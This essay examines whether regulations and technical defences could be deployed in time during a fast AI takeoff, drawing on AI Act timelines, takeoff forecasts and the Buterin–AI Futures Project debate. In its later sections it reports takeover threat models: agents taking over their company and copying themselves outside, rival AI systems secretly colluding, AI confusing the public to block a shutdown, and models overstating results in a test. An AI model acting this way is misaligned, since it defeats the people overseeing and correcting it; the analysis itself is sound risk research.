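A European Union regulation applies directly in every member country, so governments don't have to pass their own versions. It can still take years to apply in full, because the EU often sets different starting dates for different duties. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The EU amended it in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

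| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
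| Ban on "nudification" apps | not in the original | 2 December 2026 |

The amendment took effect six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. The Commission had asked for the delay largely because the technical standards for companies to follow were not ready. The duties require a company to manage risks, keep records, arrange human oversight and show that its system passes an assessment, which is hard without an agreed test. They will now begin more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act. A staged timetable gives companies time to prepare, but also time to lobby for a later date. Companies that prepared early may find that slower competitors have another 16 months to comply.

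The same amendment banned AI apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI-generated material showing child sexual abuse. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban now applies. It took effect only 128 days after the amendment entered into force, because a narrow ban needs no technical standard or certificate. The company has to stop offering the function or block it, much as Anthropic switched off a model. Lawmakers can therefore move faster when they forbid something specific than when they require companies to build a system of safeguards. But the ban took a little over a year from the Commission's proposal for the amendment in November 2025.

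American proposals for AI law were at a much earlier stage in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in Transformer, compares three of them, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

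Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it became law. For them to be in place by the end of 2028, the president would have to sign the bill by the end of June 2027. Any measure that needs a detailed rule may take longer, since CISA took two years just to propose one for incident reports. A fast takeoff that began on the day of the signing could end six months before most of the law applied.

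### From a binding rule to compliance

Companies may miss a legal deadline even when the agency meets its own deadline. Before 2021, TSA did not track how many companies followed its voluntary guidelines. CISA's earlier patching directive required agencies to report their progress but, according to SecurityWeek, did not penalise those that missed the deadlines.

Enforcement also takes time. Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, CISA would first have to suspect that a company had hidden an attack and ask it for information. If the company did not answer, CISA could issue a subpoena, and if the company ignored the subpoena, CISA could refer the matter to the Attorney General. A company that misses the 72-hour deadline could avoid reporting for months while the attackers move on to others. The threat of losing federal contracts may work better on companies that have them, and FedRAMP's threat to withdraw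 certification is simpler still.

The EU's original AI Act let the Commission fine makers of general-purpose models only from August 2026, a year after their duties began. A gap like this gives a new regulator time to hire staff and companies time to correct mistakes, but a company that expects no penalty can put off the expensive parts of compliance.

Some organisations fail to comply because they do not know how. In 2012 the US government began a programme called Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation to strengthen the security of federal networks. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office reported that some agencies had still not fully implemented it because they lacked guidance.

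## Which defences would fit inside a fast AI takeoff

The US programme to monitor federal networks was still incomplete after 14 years. Some forecasters expect AI to take about a year to go from automating programmers' work to far surpassing every human expert. If they are right, people who wait for that year to begin will have only the defences that can be deployed within it, unless AI also speeds up the slow ones.

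### Three deadlines

The best-known account of a one-year takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. Eli Lifland, another member of the team, discussed it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In the scenario, AI systems do nearly all of a leading company's programming in early 2027 and speed up research on their successors. About a year later, AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, usually called superintelligence.

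The team, now called the AI Futures Project, has since moved its forecasts later and then earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts moved from 2028 to about 2030. Then, in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved an earlier milestone, the automated coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has reached this milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. By late November 2026 he expected superintelligence in 2027, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

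Lifland's median estimate for the time from automated coder to superintelligence is two years, with a 20% chance of more than ten. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he gave a 30% chance of less than one year and a 60% chance of less than three. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought studied a narrower case, in which AI improves its own software without extra chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), they estimated a 60% chance that this would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same period.

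The most urgent warning has come from Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He had earlier argued that takeoff would be slow. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a material risk within six to 18 months (Scott 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). By a takeover he means that AI systems make the decisions and a president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). In a podcast a week later, speaking as a private citizen, he saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts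 AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

Others expect several years or much longer. The AI researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance that AI overtakes every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who describe AI as a "normal technology", reject fast takeoff. They expect AI to spread gradually and give no date for what comes after that. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project guesses from one of Narayanan and Kapoor's historical comparisons that they have 50 to 100 years in mind.

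These central forecasts are all longer than a few weeks, but people may have only weeks left by the time they act. Suppose the automated coder arrives in mid-2028 and superintelligence two years later. Someone who starts work on a defence in December 2026 has about 43 months. Someone who waits for the automated coder has 24 months, and someone who waits for a public scandal near the end may have two months. In *AI 2027*, the public learns of the danger when an employee leaks a memo to a newspaper. In the better of the scenario's two endings, the leading company then has only a few months to make its AI safe before its Chinese rival catches up.

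### What AI can already do in AI research

Forecasts of a one-year takeoff and a several-year takeoff differ largely in how quickly AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Once AI does all the coding, companies run short of chips for experiments, so progress depends on choosing the most informative experiments.

The length of a takeoff depends heavily on whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes three months. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the previous one, as in the forecast published with *AI 2027*, five doublings take about eight months and make research 32 times as fast. If each takes 20% longer than the previous one, five doublings take about 22 months. This slower pattern is the median result of the AI Futures Project's newer model when only research taste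 improves, although doublings sped up in 38% of its simulations.

Two tests from October 2026 give mixed evidence on research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

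Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested models on a harder task, inventing a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

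The results are compatible if AI is good at choosing among familiar kinds of experiments but still weak at coming up with original ideas. In that case, a takeoff would stall whenever it needed a new idea. But the models that failed Epoch AI's test were older than Opus 5.5, and a gap of a few months matters when efficiency doubles every three months.

Evidence from inside the AI companies suggests that AI is speeding up their work, though the size of the speed-up is uncertain. In surveys, Anthropic's staff estimated that one model sped up their coding 1.25 times and that another, seven months later, sped it up four times. The AI Futures Project, which reported these figures in a later 2026 update, thinks employees probably overestimate, and Kokotajlo's own estimate was a doubling. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent three months inside Anthropic studying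 the question. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites METR's report as evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research dramatically. Patel writes that three months earlier he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, and that he now expects it by 2030. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which also covers sceptics, the report led many others to revise their dates too.

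Planners should not rely on any single date. In February 2026, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* pointed out that one uncertain parameter could move the AI Futures Project's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The project has since added two more methods of estimating the date, based on coding speed-up and company revenue, and all three gave similar results.

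### What fits before each deadline

The table shows what would be in place two months, one year and three years after the warning if work started the same day.

| Defence | Two months | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent browser fix, cloud filter or cut-off of a hosted AI model | yes | yes | yes |
| Patches that owners install themselves | about 73% of machines | about 91% | about 95% |
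| Emergency order for federal agencies to patch faster | issued | in force | in force |
| Switch to SL5 at a company that has prepared | no | yes | yes |
| Doubled classes for specialists | fewer people on duty | fewer people on duty | a small gain |
| New radios for a small phone network, with the money ready | no | no | yes |
| A large transformer at one site | no | no | just, if the order goes in at once |
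| A long power line | no | no | just, if the route already has its permits |

The patching figures for two months and three years are extrapolated from the pace that Qualys measured. Two of the three-year entries and the one-year entry for SL5 depend on the paperwork being done before the warning. SL5 is the protection against state attackers that needs special buildings and chips.

Little in the first row would protect people against a physical attack or a new disease. An attacker who finds websites and browsers well defended can target a substation instead. So even a society that fully used every quick measure would have gaps where equipment takes years to replace.

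### Amdahl's law

AI might shorten the slow defences. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, described the limit on such gains in 1967, when he was asking how much faster a program runs on several processors. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times as fast and the rest keeps its old pace, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

A two-year project might spend half its time on design and paperwork and half on building. If AI did the design and paperwork ten times as fast, the project would take 13.2 months. At a hundred times as fast, it would take 12.1 months, an overall speed-up of 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. Even if that work were instant, building would still take 12 months. Most of the gain therefore comes from AI that is good but far from superhuman, and later improvements add almost nothing.

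The next table applies the same hundredfold speed-up to three of the earlier cases. The transformer's share assumes ten weeks of drawings and paperwork.

| Case | Time before | Share that AI speeds up | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent Chrome fix, to 97% of users | 23 days | 9% | 21 days |
| Large transformer | 128 weeks | 8% | 118 weeks |
| SunZia power line | 216 months | 83% | 38 months |

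SunZia would gain the most, because permitting took up most of its 18 years. But many of the delays came from disputes, which AI could not settle by writing the documents faster. If paperwork was only a third of the permitting time, the line would still take about 13 years without it.

The formula also assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. In the carrier's plan for replacing Huawei radios, the steps overlapped, so faster permits alone saved no time. Queues can reduce the gain further. If AI helps every utility finish its transformer specification in a week, the orders arrive sooner, but the factories are already full and deliver no more than before.

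However, the law applies to a fixed way of working, and AI may find a different one. A utility that can't get the transformer it wants might use AI to redesign the substation around a type that a supplier has in stock. AI that checks a program's code before release could remove the need for some patches, along with the wait for owners to install them. Such changes could save more time than speeding up the old procedure, but they are harder to count on because nobody knows in advance where they will appear.

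### Robots and AI-run factories

*AI 2027* responds to the idea that physical work sets the limit. It describes a leap in AI research in 2027, followed by what the team calls an industrial explosion in 2028 and 2029. At first AI directs human workers, who build robots. The robots then build factories that make more robots, and the cycle repeats. If this tripled the pace of the building work in the two-year project, the project would take about four months.

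That outcome depends on how many capable robots there are at the start and how fast their number doubles. Suppose there are 10,000, and it takes a million to change the pace of construction noticeably. Reaching a million takes 6.6 doublings, which is more than three years if each doubling takes six months, or 13 months if each takes two. Lifland said doubling times are hard to predict. Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Climbing a tower to replace a radio or winding the coils of a transformer is much harder.

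The scenario also assumes that governments give permission to build. The United States and China set up special zones where robots can build whatever they like, because each country fears falling behind the other. A utility's substation is unlikely to be in such a zone. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that industry has more barriers than offices do, but expects AI to help with the bureaucracy as well. It writes that once AI companies have superintelligence, they could use it to influence officials to cut red tape.

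The order of events may matter most, because the industrial explosion comes after the leap in AI research and the robots would arrive too late to defend anyone against the first superhuman systems. The robots would also depend on those systems for instructions, so a defender who relies on robots has to assume that the systems are on the defender's side.

AI guidance could help earlier than robots would. A program that watches through a technician's camera and explains each step might let a beginner do work that now needs years of practice. This could shorten the wait for specialists but not for parts.

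### Whether defences would matter at all

In *My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik, 2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in the *AI 2027* scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. He argues that if medicine can cure cancer by 2029, as it does in the scenario, the rest of the world should also be far better equipped.

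Buterin's main example is the attack that ends the scenario, in which the AI secretly infects most of humanity with engineered diseases. He suggests that cleaner air in buildings could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected by a factor of 3, and better immune protection by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A measles patient who would infect 15 people in a population without immunity would then infect about 0.8, and the outbreak would shrink. Sensors that detect unknown viruses would make a silent release harder. He argues that even partial protection could help, because an AI that already holds a strong position might not risk an attack that could fail.

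These defences are slow to deploy because they need equipment in a great many buildings. Buterin concedes that many of his proposals are unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but he argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install lamps and filters. His argument requires that the leading AI not control the police and other security forces everywhere, not be able to disable everyone else's defences by hacking them, and not dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

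The AI Futures Project was answering different critics, Narayanan and Kapoor, but its arguments apply here too. It accepts that monitoring and similar controls are useful while AI is close to human level and can give people time to find better solutions. It expects these controls to fail against a far more capable system, just as a good password fails against an intelligence service, which will find another way in. Slow-moving defences are the most vulnerable, because the attacker can study them for months and choose a different route.

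The project also doubts that defenders would have an AI they could trust. If the attacker's and the defender's systems both have goals of their own, it writes, "then there is no defense". Near the end of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems are supposed to guard against each other but strike a secret deal instead. This is the main point of dispute with Buterin. Suppose each of two systems has a 50% chance of being untrustworthy. If the chances are independent, both are untrustworthy in 25% of cases, and at least one can be trusted in the other 75%. If the developers use the same training methods and make the same mistakes, both are untrustworthy in close to 50% of cases. Leading developers do use similar methods. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Both points favour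 the AI Futures Project's view, at least until someone develops an approach that works.

Buterin is more convincing than the project on the size of the lead. The project's scenario requires one system, or a few that cooperate, to be far ahead of everything else. If several companies stay within months of each other, defenders have AI nearly as capable as the attacker. He therefore worries about policies that help one developer win a race, and favours spreading advanced AI widely enough to preserve a balance of power.

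Kapoor and Narayanan focus mainly on people who misuse AI, and they want ordinary work on resilience to begin now. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that restricting access to powerful models gains at most a few months, because rivals and downloadable models catch up. A cheaper way to train models could suddenly make the restriction ineffective. Better defences in schools, hospitals and power companies would remain useful however the dangerous capability spread. They propose paying security experts to find flaws in these institutions' systems and checking orders for synthetic DNA more thoroughly.

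They support this with the history of fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers long ago surpassed people at this, and anyone could download them, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. The comparison is weaker for organisations that take months to install a patch. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology, and do not expect a smooth transition.

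They also explain why governments have done so little of this work. Resilience needs laws, budgets and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict an AI company with one order. The AI Futures Project opposes several of their conclusions but regards them as mostly allies, and it too regrets that earlier generations left crises until late. So the people who expect a takeoff within a few years and those who reject that forecast both see value in starting early, but they disagree about whether that would be enough.

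### When the quick measures run through a few companies

Nearly every defence that can be deployed within two months depends on a few central channels. Google sends out Chrome's updates, Cloudflare filters traffic for many websites, and a handful of AI companies can cut off access to their models. An attacker who took control of one of these channels could reach millions of machines as quickly as its owner can. CrowdStrike accidentally caused widespread harm in 78 minutes with one faulty file, and an attacker would choose a more damaging one.

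Buterin warns that a powerful AI could easily turn top-down defences into weapons. He would rather "armor the sheep" by making each potential victim harder to hurt. Kapoor and Narayanan make the related argument that restrictions on AI models are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint.

The attacker might be an AI system that defenders already use. For example, AI agents write many of the fixes and tests for Chrome, and a developer reviews the result. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) relays a scenario from Christiano in which an AI company's own agents take control of the company and copy themselves to outside computers, and billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure. In that case, the company could not protect anyone by closing accounts or turning off its model, because the agents would control the switches and would also be running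 elsewhere.

An emergency shutdown order might not work much better. Anthropic obeyed the government's letter of 12 June within hours because its staff knew who had sent it and what it required. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks a hostile AI could recruit human allies and confuse the public about who was to blame. People might not know whether an AI was out of control or a government was abusing its power, and some would oppose the shutdown.

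One reply is that attackers can target these channels whether or not defenders use them. If Google stopped sending security fixes through Chrome's update system, an attacker could still try to take the system over, and users would be exposed to other threats in the meantime. Early in a takeoff, many attackers will probably be criminals and governments using AI, and quick central measures work well against those who have not broken into the provider. But AI companies may not keep such attackers out. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms.

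Vendors can also make an update channel harder to misuse by requiring two reviewers to approve every update. If each reviewer spots 90% of malicious changes and they work independently, one malicious change in 100 gets past both. If both rely on the same AI model to read the code, and that model has a blind spot or is hostile, as many as one in ten gets through. Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow and will need AI to check AI. Reviewers could use models from different developers, which helps to the extent that the models do not share faults.

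Releasing updates in stages protects against accidents better than against sabotage, because a malicious change can stay inactive until every machine has it. Using several suppliers limits the damage, since an attacker who takes over one browser's updates does not control updates to the others. But small suppliers often release fixes more slowly, as Fedora did with Chromium, and an organisation that uses several products has more to keep updated.

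The most dependable fallbacks, such as a hospital generator, an offline backup or a hand-operated pump, need no channel. An attacker cannot disable them by taking over a vendor, but organisations need to have them ready beforehand.

Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training methods until they can keep thieves out, which he expects to take months, possibly six to 12. He admits few people share this view. A vendor that first had to secure its own update system might face a similar wait. If that took nine months, a browser fix that now reaches most users in 23 days would take almost ten months to become reliable against an attacker who could compromise that system.
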